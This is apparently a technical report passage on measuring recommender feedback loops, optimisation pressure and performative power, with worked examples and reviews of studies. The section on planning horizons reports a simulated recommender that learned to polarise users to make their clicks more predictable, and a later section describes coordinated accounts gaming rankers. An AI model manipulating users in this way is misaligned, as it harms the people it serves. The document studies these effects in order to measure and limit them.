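*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* is some evidence against dismissing stated preferences, even though people may tell a researcher that they want sober reporting because it sounds good, and economists have long tended to trust what people do over what they say. The paper compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on actual wants and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Some of what people say they want therefore seems to predict how they feel afterwards.

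Platforms already use a little of this information. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many of the platforms predict users' answers to survey questions about posts and use the predictions in ranking. In October 2026 Facebook began letting users describe in their own words what they want to see more or less of (WAM, *Meta introduces new feature to customise suggested Facebook content*, 2026). Engagement still dominates ranking, partly because a platform gets far more clicks than survey answers.

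### How far ahead the system plans

A ranker's planning horizon is how far into the future it counts reward. In reinforcement learning, designers usually set the horizon with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1:

total = reward now + γ × (reward next period) + γ² × (reward in the period after that) + …

With γ = 0, the system counts only the next reaction. As γ gets closer to 1, it gives up more now for a gain later.

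With discounting, the calm feed in the earlier two-week example is worth 20 + 20γ clicks and the angry one 15 + 40γ, so the angry feed is worth more when γ exceeds 0.25. Even a ranker that gives next week's clicks just over a quarter of the weight of this week's will therefore score higher by making the user angry. If γ applies per day, the threshold is about 0.82, because 0.82⁷ ≈ 0.25.

Evans and Kasirzadeh called this "user tampering" in an early theoretical paper, *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021). They simulated a news recommender trained by Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each choice in each situation and updates the estimate after every try. Without being programmed to do so, the recommender learned to polarise the simulated users with its early recommendations, because polarised users responded more reliably to later ones.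 The simulated users were designed so that they could be polarised, so the result shows that such a recommender can find this strategy where it exists, but not whether real readers change that much or that predictably.

A longer horizon can also be good for users. In the study of ideal preferences, the tempting recommendations got more clicks but made people less inclined to come back. A ranker optimised only for the next click would choose them, while one optimised for next year's visits might not. The effect on users depends on whether the most profitable way to keep them is to please them or to change them, which a rater can't determine from the length of the horizon alone.

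There is little evidence on deployed systems. Meta, YouTube and Spotify have used reinforcement learning, but a rater can't tell from that what discount factor they chose. X's published formula appears to have a short time horizon. It adds up one viewer's predicted reactions to one post, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes no term for what the viewer will do next week. The nearest thing to planning is a rule that can lift one post by a little-known author to around slot 15 or 16, which gives up a little predicted engagement now to learn how people react to the post.

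The company also optimises when it chooses between versions of the ranker. Milli and colleagues note that platforms test new versions on live users and keep the ones that bring people back. Suppose a company tries twenty sets of weights for three months each and keeps the one with the most returning users. If one set keeps people coming back by making them angrier, the company may well choose it, even though each version of the ranker optimised only for the next reaction. The system as a whole then has a horizon of three months. As well as γ, a rater should ask how long these tests run and which metric the company uses to choose between versions.

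### Using pressure in a rating

Ranking systems by bits of optimisation pressure alone can put a harmless system above a worrying one. A search tool for doctors that picks 10 papers out of 30 million applies more than 21 bits of selection, but if it picks the most relevant papers, it only saves time. A feed that applies two bits in favour of whatever makes teenagers feel worst about themselves would be far more worrying.

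The amount of pressure shows how much a flaw in the objective matters. Suppose a post's score adds how much the user will value it to how much it will annoy them, and the two vary independently and by equal amounts. If the scores follow a bell curve, half of the selected posts' lead over the average post comes from annoyance. That lead is small under one bit of selection but large under seven, where the user gets posts that are both much more valuable and much more annoying. If higher-scoring posts tend to be ones the user values less, as was apparently the case for Democrats on X in 2024, harder selection makes the feed worse by the user's own standards.

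The more serious weakness is access. Even X, which publishes more than its rivals, keeps part of its system private. Before X published its weights in August, researchers complained that the code it had released earlier in the year was of little use for understanding the feed, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The weights answer part of that complaint. For most other platforms, an outside rater has to infer pressure from signs like these:

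- How many of the top ten posts in the ranked feed also appear among the ten newest from followed accounts. Low overlap means that the ranker is choosing actively, though it doesn't reveal what for.
- How old the top posts are and how many come from strangers. A feed full of two-day-old posts by people the user has never heard of is a long way from a chronological one.
- Whether ranked posts attract more replies per like than baseline posts with a similar number of views. If so, the objective may favour replies, although popular posts could also attract arguments for other reasons.
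- How quickly a test account's feed changes after it lingers on a few posts about one subject. This shows how sensitive the ranker is to behaviour.
- How users rate twenty or so posts from both feeds when they don't know which is which. This is the best outside check on the objective, and a few hundred volunteers are enough to detect differences of the size that Milli and colleagues found.
- What the company's engineers and executives write about reinforcement learning, surveys of users, the length of live tests and the numbers that decide them. A rater should note the date of each document, since X announced its new reading-time models only two months after publishing its weights.

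## Defining the strength of the feedback loop

Optimisation pressure describes how a ranker uses its current predictions. Those predictions come from a model that learned from earlier feeds, so today's feed also affects later ones. Nearly every large feed has this loop, so a rater comparing two of them needs to know how much of a change in today's feed comes back in later ones.

### One cycle

Suppose a feed shows a user 100 posts a day, 10 of them about cycling. An engineer changes a setting, and the number of cycling posts rises to 12. The user clicks on some of the extra posts, the platform retrains its model overnight, and the new model predicts a little more interest in cycling. The next day's feed has 13 cycling posts. The initial increase of 2 posts led to 1 more, so the loop gain, g, is 0.5.

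If g stays the same, that extra post brings back half a post on average the day after, then a quarter, and so on:

total change = first change × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = first change × 1/(1 − g)

With g = 0.5 the sum is 2, so the feed ends up with 14 cycling posts instead of 12.

| Loop gain | Total change ÷ first change | Further cycles to reach 90% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
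| 0.9 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 44 |
| 1 | No finite limit | Never |

The gain, g, is the product of the strengths of the links in the cycle. If each extra cycling post brings 0.25 more clicks, and each extra click brings 2 more posts after retraining, g is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The platform could halve g by making the model respond half as strongly to each click, even if the user behaved as before.

More clicks don't always sustain the feedback loop. If the user clicks on 20% of cycling posts both before and after the change, a model that already predicts 20% will keep that prediction, and g is 0. The loop continues only if the user's interest grows or the model counts the effect of exposure as interest. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes two sources of this error. People can click only on posts they see, so the lack of a click may mean only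 that the post wasn't shown, and posts near the top get attention regardless of their merits. Better statistics can correct these errors, but they can't reverse a change in the user's interest.

The gain can also be negative. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) calls loops like this self-negating, and loops that confirm their own predictions self-fulfilling. If a user quickly tires of cycling posts, the feed could have a gain of −0.5, and the total change would then be two thirds of the first change.

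### Gains close to 1

A small error in g matters much more when g is near 1 than when it is near 0.5. Raising g from 0.50 to 0.55 moves the multiplier from 2 to about 2.2, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the multiplier from 10 to 20. A rater who measures g as 0.90, give or take 0.05, knows only that the multiplier is somewhere between 6.7 and 20. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting the gain, which makes the estimate look precise.

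The formula also assumes a constant gain, so it can predict a share above 100%. If cycling starts at 20% of the feed, the first change adds 5 points, and g is 0.95, the formula gives a final share of 120%. In practice, the gain should fall as the topic takes up more of the feed. Suppose the gain is 0.9 when cycling has a 20% share, and falls in proportion to the share of the feed that isn't about cycling. With the same 5-point first change, the constant-gain formula gives a final share of 70%, but calculating each cycle with the falling gain gives about 41%. A gain that starts above 1 also need not fill the whole feed with one topic, because the share grows quickly only until the gain drops below 1, and then it can level off.

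Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, derive the same multiplier for models that learn partly from their own output, such as an image tagger whose tags end up in its next training set. In each round, people label m new examples and the model labels k. If the model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ in each round, then on average it stays within δ × (m + k)/m of the bias in the original human-labelled data. If g is the model's share of the new labels, k/(m + k), this limit equals δ/(1 − g). When people supply one in five new labels, the limit is 5δ.

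The closest equivalent of human labels in a feed is behaviour that the ranker didn't influence, such as searches or clicks in a randomly ordered feed. If that made up 5% of a platform's training data, the same reasoning would give a g of 0.95. The real gain would probably be much lower, because a click on a ranked post is still a person's choice and provides some accurate information about them.

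### Performative prediction

The general theory of such loops comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). A prediction is performative if it influences the thing it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in their survey of the field, also called *Performative Prediction*, that recommendations work in a similar way. When a model predicts that someone will like a video, the recommender system displays it prominently, which makes the person more likely to watch it.

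Standard machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whatever model a company deploys. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the data that people produce under a model with parameters θ, the numbers set during training. The company fits a new model to D(θ), deploys it, collects new data and repeats. A model is stable if retraining on the data collected under it returns the same model.

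Their measure of sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes:

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

The distance between two sets of data is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, counting both how much data has to move and how far. If ε is 0, people behave the same under every model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

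ε < γ/β

| Term | Meaning in the theory | Meaning for a feed |
|---|---|---|
| ε | How far the data move when the model changes | How much users' behaviour changes when the ranking does |
| β | How strongly a change in the data pulls on the model during training | How far a few more clicks on cycling posts shift the model |
| γ | How sharply the training error rises away from the best model | How firmly training holds the model to one answer, which a penalty on extreme parameters can strengthen |

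Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an upper limit on the size of the loop gain as measured in the theory.

One of the paper's examples, a biased coin, can be restated in terms of clicks. Suppose a user would click on 60% of cycling posts if predictions had no influence, and each point above 50% that the model predicts adds 0.3 of a point to the real click rate. Successive models predict 10, 13 and then 13.9 points above 50%, and the predictions settle at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 14.3 points. The model then predicts a click rate of 64.3%, which matches the user's actual rate.

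This model is perfectly accurate, yet it has changed the user. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model collects never contradict it. A platform's report that its predictions have stopped drifting therefore doesn't show a rater how much users had changed by then.

The model with the lowest error is different from the stable one. By the paper's formula, it predicts a click rate of 75%, and the user then clicks 67.5% of the time. Although this prediction is 7.5 points too high, the model's average squared error is 0.225, compared with 0.230 for the stable model, because behaviour further from 50–50 is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of reducing error steering, as opposed to learning. Ordinary retraining wouldn't find the steering model, but a company might find it by testing many models on live users and keeping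 the one with the lowest error.

When ε is too large, retraining may never settle. For example, a person might watch cooking videos only when their feed has few of them. The retrained model fills the feed with cooking videos, the person stops watching them, the model removes them, and the cycle starts again. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated loan applicants who adjust their details to get a better credit score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when sensitivity was low and failed to settle when it was high. Only the setting with ε = 0.01 met the formal condition, but retraining also settled at a higher ε, so the condition can be stricter than necessary.

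A rater can't simply calculate ε, β and γ for a real feed. The theorem requires a training error with a single well-defined minimum, which the neural networks in modern rankers generally lack. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that relaxes this requirement by measuring sensitivity in predictions instead of parameters. The basic theory also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever a company deploys it, but a user who has spent a month getting angrier probably won't respond to last month's model as they did the first time.

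### When interests run away

A loop could in principle have no stable point because the user's interests keep growing. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's interest in each item as a number that rises when the user clicks on the item and falls when they see it and don't click. In the paper's terms, the interest is degenerate if it moves without limit from where it started. In weak degeneracy it may come back between extremes, while in strong degeneracy it moves away permanently.

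Their simplest version is a linear rule:

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. With g = 1 + k, this equals b/(1 − g), the loop-gain formula again. If k is above 0, g is above 1 and interest almost always grows exponentially.

With randomness added, degeneracy needs only a technical condition and that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below that level. If the feed keeps showing the item forever, interest will eventually pass any limit, and the recommender affects only how fast this happens. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user with 100 possible items, five shown at a time. Four of their five recommenders quickly narrowed the feed to the same few items. The fifth, which chose at random, also pushed interests towards extremes, but much more slowly. The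 best remedies they found were to keep exploring at random and to add new items at a steady rate, so that no single item has to keep appearing.

Jiang and colleagues show that the result also holds when interest is measured on a bounded scale, where a degenerate interest approaches one end instead of growing without limit. A more important assumption is that nothing reliably pulls interest back. The simulated user never gets bored, isn't influenced by friends, and doesn't lose interest in cooking when they become keener on cycling. The theory is therefore best read as a worst case. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they treat users and items as independent and that real interests are hard to observe.

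Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, start from nearly the opposite assumption. Their users have inner beliefs that pull their opinions back, and without recommendations those opinions settle. Instability is still possible if the platform's objective rewards engagement too heavily. When every user and topic has the same weights, a sufficient condition for avoiding the problem is:

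P + C > (E + 2C)² ÷ 4(X + C)

E is the weight on engagement, P is the combined penalties for polarised opinions and for moving people away from where they would otherwise settle, C is the penalty for recommendations far from the user's current opinion, and X is the penalty for pushing too hard. With P = 2 and C = X = 1, an engagement weight of 2 passes the test because 3 is greater than 2, while a weight of 4 fails because 3 is less than 4.5. Failing doesn't prove that a loop is unstable, but the paper gives examples of failing loops that are. Users with firm beliefs therefore make a runaway loop less likely but don't rule it out.

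### Performative power

Loop gain tells a rater how a change grows once it has started. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how far a platform could move people by choosing a different algorithm:

P = maximum over f in F of the average over u in U of dist(z(u), z_f(u))

U is the group of people, and F is the set of algorithms the platform could deploy. z(u) is what person u does now, z_f(u) is what they would do under algorithm f, and dist is the distance between the two. P here is not the penalty from the previous formula. When behaviour is partly random, the formula uses the expected distance.

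Their main example is a video platform. If U consists of viewers, z could be the time each one spends on a genre such as radical content, and dist could be the difference in minutes. If U consists of creators, z could describe the length and type of their videos, and P would measure how much a new algorithm could change what they make.

Suppose the platform has three viewers and two alternative algorithms. The table gives each viewer's weekly minutes of radical content:

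| Viewer | Now | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 33 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Average distance from now | – | 6.7 | 3 |

Performative power is 6.7 minutes, the value for Algorithm A. Yet A leaves total viewing at 60 minutes, so an experiment that compared only averages would find no effect. The measure avoids the problem in the petition example, where gained and lost signatures partly cancelled out. Because the average distance can never be smaller than the net change, any change that a platform or researcher tests still gives a minimum for P. Hardt and colleagues take one such minimum from search advertising, where moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, or 21% of the second slot's usual rate.

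P depends heavily on which algorithms F includes. A video platform could deploy an algorithm that showed everyone a blank screen, and viewing would fall to zero. If F included that algorithm, P would be at least the average viewing time on any platform, so it would not measure the effect of ranking. A rater should limit F to algorithms that the platform might plausibly use, such as a chronological feed or one that weights replies differently.

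Which people are counted matters just as much. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a thought experiment about Google's power over a price-comparison site. Google supplies 80% of the site's search referrals, and 70% of those come while the site is in one of the top two results. If Google moved the site down, it would lose about 53% of those clicks. Multiplying the three percentages gives a loss of about 30% of the site's search traffic, much less than 53%. A system has little power if it strongly affects only a small part of people's behaviour, or if it reaches a large audience that barely responds.

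As with the flood warning, a large effect needn't be a harmful one, and Hardt and colleagues stress that performative power doesn't measure harm.

### One without the other

A city's bus app might list routes using a fixed, handwritten rule. It keeps no record of what passengers choose and never retrains, so its loop gain is 0. But if most passengers take the first route listed, changing the rule could move a third of all passengers to another route. If dist is 1 when a passenger changes route and 0 otherwise, the app's performative power is at least 0.33.

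An online shop might have the opposite combination, a strong feedback loop with little performative power. A strip at the bottom of each page shows "popular" products, and the software wrongly counts every display as a sign of interest. Products that appear often therefore appear even more often, with a gain of 0.9. But hardly anyone scrolls that far, and no plausible ordering would change what more than one shopper in 10,000 buys, so the strip's performative power over purchases is at most about 0.0001.

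In most feeds the two measures interact over time. If a new algorithm initially adds one minute of weekly viewing and the weekly gain is 0.8, the increase eventually reaches five minutes a week. A one-week test would measure only the initial one-minute increase, which is a valid lower bound on the platform's power but a poor estimate of it.

### What a loop-strength figure must name

"The loop gain is 0.8" isn't enough for another rater to use. A usable version might be: "Among adults who had an account on 1 March, each extra cycling post in the feed brings 0.8 more after the next daily retraining, measured over 30 days." It names four things:

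- The variable. The shop's gain of 0.9 applies to what appears on the page. The gain for purchases could be close to 0, and someone's opinions could change by a different amount again.
- The population. Suppose g is 0.5 for half of users and 0.95 for the rest. The average gain of 0.725 implies a multiplier of 3.6, but the average of the two groups' multipliers, 2 and 20, is 11. De Pasquale and colleagues describe one reason for groups to differ. When a model is less accurate for some users, they get less relevant posts, engage less and so provide less data to improve it.
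- The retraining interval. If a platform retrains daily with a gain of 0.8, a first change of one post grows to about 4.2 after a week. A rater who mistook the week for a single cycle would calculate a gain of 3.2 and expect the loop to run away, although it actually levels off at 5. The interval can also affect whether and how quickly retraining settles. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that deploying every small update works well when feedback is weak, while collecting more data between deployments settles faster when it is strong.
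- The horizon. After ten further cycles, a loop with a gain of 0.9 has multiplied the first change by 6.9 and one with a gain of 0.95 by 8.6. They look similar at that point, but if their gains stay constant they end at 10 and 20.

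## Estimating the feedback loop in simulations and live systems

A simulated feedback loop is the easiest kind to study because a researcher can rerun the same two years of shopping, changing one thing each time. No platform can do this with real people. The drawback is that the researcher also has to invent the shoppers' behaviour.

### Simulated shoppers

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, started with real Amazon purchase histories from 2,191 people. They trained seven recommenders on the first months of data and simulated 24 months of shopping, retraining the recommenders every month on the simulated purchases. They took the number of items each person buys each day from the real data and simulated which product categories the person buys, such as coffee or vitamins.

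The adoption rate is the probability that a simulated shopper buys something from the recommender's list of 20. When they don't, they choose from a pool of 40% popular items, 40% items they have bought before and 20% items new to them. The researchers varied the adoption rate from 0, where nobody follows recommendations, to 1, where everybody always does.

They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly and approaches 1 when a few items get nearly all of them. As adoption rose from 0 to 1, individual shoppers spread their purchases more evenly. The average shopper's Gini fell by 11% with LightGCN, which learns from the network of who bought what, and by 35% with NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate of the seven recommenders. But across all shoppers, purchases became more concentrated with most recommenders, and LightGCN reduced collective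 variety by 28%. NeuMF was the exception, with about the same concentration at full adoption as at none.

Both changes can happen at once if people who used to buy mostly their own favourites start splitting their purchases among the same 20 bestsellers. This is almost exactly what happened with LightGCN, which recommended only the 20 most popular items. The average overlap between two shoppers' purchases rose by up to 110%. With NeuMF, the overlap fell by up to 33%.

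### Varying adoption or varying time

A follow-up study, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict part of this. It ran eight recommenders on data from 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm, again with 24 monthly retrainings. At the end of the runs, higher adoption generally went with more individual variety, mildly on Amazon and strongly on Last.fm. But within each run, that variety fell month after month, whatever the adoption rate.

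These invented Gini coefficients for individual shoppers show how both can be true:

| Adoption rate | Month 1 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Comparing the two adoption rates in month 24 shows that recommendations add variety, but variety falls over time at both rates.

The 2026 paper seems to go too far in calling the gain in individual variety illusory because it erodes over time. The paper reports the decline at every adoption rate simulated, including 0, where no shopper follows the recommender. Part of the decline must therefore come from something other than the recommender, probably the rule that makes simulated shoppers return to popular items and past purchases. The difference rule uses zero adoption as the baseline, and by that measure the recommender still lowers the Gini by 0.10 in month 24 of the invented table.

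A lower Gini doesn't always mean that people discover new things, either. Someone who buys coffee eight times, soap once and socks once has a Gini of 0.47. If they switch to buying coffee four times and soap and socks three times each, it falls to 0.07, although they haven't bought anything new. On Last.fm, the recommender SpectralCF lowered the Gini by redistributing people's listening among artists they already played.

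The result for all shoppers together is clearer, at least in retail. With SpectralCF on the Amazon data, the collective Gini was 0.71 at zero adoption and 0.95 at full adoption. Coffee, the most popular item, sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while electrical outlets sold 86% less. Concentration grew more slowly over the months, as one would expect if the loop gain falls when popular items have little room left to grow. Concentration changed much less on Last.fm, so the retail result may not apply to other kinds of service.

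Neither study estimates g. Raising the adoption rate strengthens the loop, but it also directly makes people buy more recommended items, even if the model were never retrained. To isolate the loop, a researcher has to keep adoption the same and change only the retraining.

An early simulation came closer to doing this. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, gave 100 simulated users recommenders that either trained once or retrained at every step. After a single training, users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to the level that ideal recommendations would produce. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one made similar users' choices more alike than ideal recommendations would, without making those choices more useful to them. The comparison isn't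 perfectly clean, because the recommenders that trained once had 50 steps of data from before any recommendations, while the others had 10. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a tool for simulating recommenders, repeated the comparison with 400 trials per recommender instead of ten.

These results all depend on how the simulated people behave. In the retail simulations, the adoption rate never changes, so a shopper with a rate of 1 who sees the same 20 bestsellers for two years keeps buying them. A real shopper would probably start ignoring the list. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge that their 2025 framework leaves out price, brand loyalty and the appeal of novelty, and that it still needs to be checked against real long-term data. A rater can use simulations to see which outcomes are possible and which designs seem riskier, but the effect in a real shop could be much larger or smaller.

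### Coordinated accounts

Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) used simulation in *CoSimRec* to test whether a group of accounts acting together can use the feedback loop to reach people outside the group. Their main measure was the share of ordinary users' recommendation slots filled by the group's content. They ran each simulation with and without the coordinated activity, keeping the users, items, recommender and random seed the same. The "lift" is the difference between the two shares.

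The matched run matters because the promoted items make up 40 of the 1,000 available. Even a random ranker would give them about 4% of the slots, and subtracting the matched run removes that share. These are the average lifts over ten pairs of runs:

| Data | Random order | Most popular first | Ranker that uses several signals, including reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (MIND) | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.084 |
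| Films (MovieLens) | 0.000 | 0.141 | 0.156 |
| Music (LastFM) | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.394 |

A lift of 0.470 means the coordinated activity gave the group an extra 4.7 places in the average list of ten. A random ranker ignores reactions, so the group gained nothing from it. Lift also varied widely with the type of model. On the music data, two models that both learn hidden patterns of taste but train towards different objectives had lifts of 0.259 and 0.015.

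In the same work, Li and colleagues compared several defences. Lowering the scores of items that receive suspiciously synchronised activity reduced the group's share in all six settings tested. Making lists more diverse often had no effect or made things worse. The simulated defence detected synchronisation without error, but a real one would sometimes penalise fans or protesters who have good reasons to act together.

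The lift isn't a loop gain. A related measure, the extra exposures divided by the number of coordinated interactions, is close to the number of further exposures that each reaction brings, which is one of the two links in g. But this measure is a total over 30 rounds, so it includes later cycles of the loop as well as the first.

The main runs have only 200 simulated users. On the music data, the lift shrank when the researchers added users without adding coordinated activity. With a click model fitted to real news readers, the lift on news rose from 0.085 to 0.102, but that model predicted real clicks only somewhat better than chance. The lift measures only what people are shown, not whether the content persuades them.

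### Separating taste from influence in a ratings log

In a simulation, the researcher knows what each user likes, but a real log doesn't show which ratings the recommender influenced. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Sinha, Gleich and Ramani, 2017) tries to separate users' own taste from that influence using a single snapshot of the ratings.

They assume that the recommender suggests items similar to those a user has already rated, and that the user follows and agrees with a suggestion with probability α. The resulting ratings lead to further suggestions, so the log contains the true ratings, plus a first round of influence, plus a smaller second round, and so on. This is the same kind of sum as the one for loop gain.

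The next step is to break the table of ratings into separate patterns, such as "people who like one war film like others", and measure the strength of each. Their solution is equivalent to this formula:

observed strength = true strength ÷ (1 − α × true strength²)

The term α × true strength² has the same role as g. If a pattern has an observed strength of 2, its true strength is 0.78 and its gain is 0.61 when α is 1, but its true strength is 1 and its gain is 0.5 when α is 0.5. The log is identical in both cases, so the estimate of g depends on α, which the researcher has to assume. Sinha and colleagues set α to 1 for all their real data because that made the recommender's influence easiest to see. They also assume that every gain is below 1, so the method cannot detect a runaway loop.

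The method is more useful for comparing logs. The researchers score each one by the share of its ratings that show signs of influence:

| Ratings log | Source of feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Jester (jokes) | None | 0.04–0.05 |
| MusicLab, download counts hidden | None | 0.11 |
| MusicLab, download counts shown | Other people's downloads | 0.15 |
| Netflix | Recommender | 0.27 |
| MovieLens, three releases | Recommender | 0.28, 0.30, 0.38 |

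The order is as expected, which is decent evidence that the score detects something real. But MusicLab scored 0.11 even when users couldn't see the download counts, so a score around that level, such as the 0.12 for a set of food reviews, doesn't show a loop.

Netflix's score is also hard to interpret. Sinha and colleagues suggest it is lower than MovieLens's because Netflix's recommender matched people's tastes better. It could equally be lower because Netflix's users paid less attention to the recommendations.

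### Moving search results at random

An experiment avoids most of these assumptions, and outsiders can sometimes run one without the platform's help. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built Powermeter, a browser extension that rearranges search results before the user sees them. For each search, it randomly leaves the page alone, swaps two results, or hides the adverts and shopping boxes. The change takes about 40 milliseconds, which is too short for people to notice.

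Over five months, 85 volunteers made about 57,000 clicks, nearly all of them on Google. The top result normally got 43% of clicks, but only 24% when the extension swapped it with the second. Swapping it with the third lowered its share by 27 percentage points. When a page combined a swap, adverts and a shopping box, the top result got 66% fewer clicks than it would have without them.

The first swap implies that Google's performative power over clicks on the top result is at least 0.19, because Google could easily make the same change itself. That is about 40 times the bound of 0.0048 that Hardt and colleagues derived from search adverts, largely because people click on ordinary results far more often than on adverts.

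Powermeter measures only one part of a feedback loop, which is how exposure changes clicks. It can't measure how those clicks change later rankings. The calculation also assumes that rearranging a page doesn't affect how someone behaves in their next search, which is partly why the researchers kept the changes small. In the European Commission's case against Google, an experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because its changes made the results noticeably worse.

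The volunteers were people the researchers knew or contacted directly, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. But in its case, the Commission reported a similar effect in the UK for a move of two places, which suggests the size is about right.

### Adding noise to live predictions

To measure the whole feedback loop, *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposes that a platform add a little random noise to each of its predictions. If later predictions move with the noise, the system has feedback.

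Suppose a platform flips a coin for each prediction and raises or lowers it by 1 point. The raised predictions are then 2 points above the lowered ones on average. After the next retraining, the platform compares the model's new predictions for the same items, before adding any more noise. If the items it had raised now average 1 point above the items it had lowered, half of the original difference has fed back into the model's predictions, and g is 0.5.

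*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) explains that more noise gives a more precise estimate but worse predictions for users. If predictions naturally vary by about 10 points and the noise is 1 point, the standard error of g is about 0.1 with 10,000 independent predictions and 0.01 with a million. A large platform makes far more predictions than that every day, so it could use noise too small for anyone to notice.

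This method gives the gain for predictions. The gain for what users see could differ, because a small change in a score often doesn't change the order of the posts.

### A holdout design

A holdout is a group of users whom the platform leaves out of a change so that it can compare them with everyone else. To measure a loop, the platform leaves some users out of the retraining. These steps would work for the cycling example from the previous section:

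1. Choose the variable, population, retraining interval and horizon. Here they are cycling posts per user per day, adults who had an account on 1 March, daily retraining and 30 days.
2. Divide users at random into four groups and give each group its own copy of the model.
3. Freeze the model for two of the groups, along with the record of past behaviour that it reads for each user. Let the other two copies retrain every day, each using only its own group's reactions.
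4. In one frozen group and one retrained group, change a setting so that the feed shows two more cycling posts a day.
5. Count the cycling posts in each group's feeds on day 30.

Suppose these are the results:

| Model | Setting unchanged | Setting changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 10.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| Retrained daily | 11.0 | 16.0 | 5.0 |

The frozen groups give the first change, 2 posts, because their models can't learn from the extra clicks. The retrained groups give the total change, 5 posts. Since the total is the first change divided by 1 − g,

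g = 1 − (first change ÷ total change) = 1 − 2.0/5.0 = 0.6

The estimate needs the group with a retrained model and an unchanged setting, which is easy to leave out. This group's feeds went from 10 to 11 cycling posts without a change in the setting, perhaps because a big race made more people click on cycling. A rater who compared 16 posts with the original 10 would include that extra post in the total change, and so calculate a change of 6 and a g of 0.67.

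The result should also be reported as a range. If the first change is between 1.8 and 2.2 posts and the total change is between 4.5 and 5.5, g could be from 0.51 to 0.67, and the multiplier from about 2.0 to 3.1.

A frozen model gradually becomes out of date, which may make people use the feed less. A platform can instead keep retraining the holdout's model on data that the loop hasn't affected, such as clicks in a randomly ordered feed. This keeps the model current, but some users have to put up with the random ordering.

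### How holdouts go wrong

The most serious problem is that most platforms train one model on all users' data, so clicks from the group with extra cycling posts also change the comparison group's feeds. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias.

The error can be large. Suppose 0.2 of the 0.6 gain comes from each user's own history and 0.4 from what the model learns from all users. If all the groups share one retrained model, the 0.4 part raises cycling posts equally for everyone and cancels out of the comparison. The group with the changed setting is then only 2.5 posts above its comparison group instead of 5, and the rater calculates a g of 0.2 instead of 0.6. Changing the size of the group doesn't fix this. The same error can occur when a platform adds noise to individual predictions, because changes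 in what the model learns from everyone affect the raised and lowered items alike.

The symbiosis bias paper uses theory and simulations to compare three remedies. A platform can put people with similar interests in the same group, train each model only on its own group's data, or divide both the users and the items between the groups. Which works best depends on the algorithms, the number of users available and the size of the catalogue. The holdout above uses separate training data, so each model learns from less data than the real one. If having less data makes a model respond differently to clicks, its gain will differ too.

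Freezing only part of the loop causes a smaller error. Rankers such as LinkedIn's use each user's recent behaviour whenever they build a feed. If the platform stops retraining but keeps updating that history, feedback continues through the history. In the example, the frozen groups would then differ by 2.5 posts instead of 2, and g would be estimated as 0.5.

A test can also be too short. A month is plenty for a daily loop with a gain of 0.6, but some loops take much longer to complete a cycle. If the same loop ran once a month, the rater would get these estimates:

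| Length of test | Total change so far | Estimated g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.2 | 0.38 |
| 3 months | 4.4 | 0.54 |
| 6 months | 4.9 | 0.59 |

The rater can get a better early estimate by dividing each month's increase by the previous one. The first increase is 2 posts and the next month's is 1.2, so the estimated gain is 0.6. But this works only if the gain is constant and the test includes at least one full cycle. If people slowly start following cycling accounts, or creators start making more cycling videos because they see an audience for them, even a careful one-month test could miss most of the loop.

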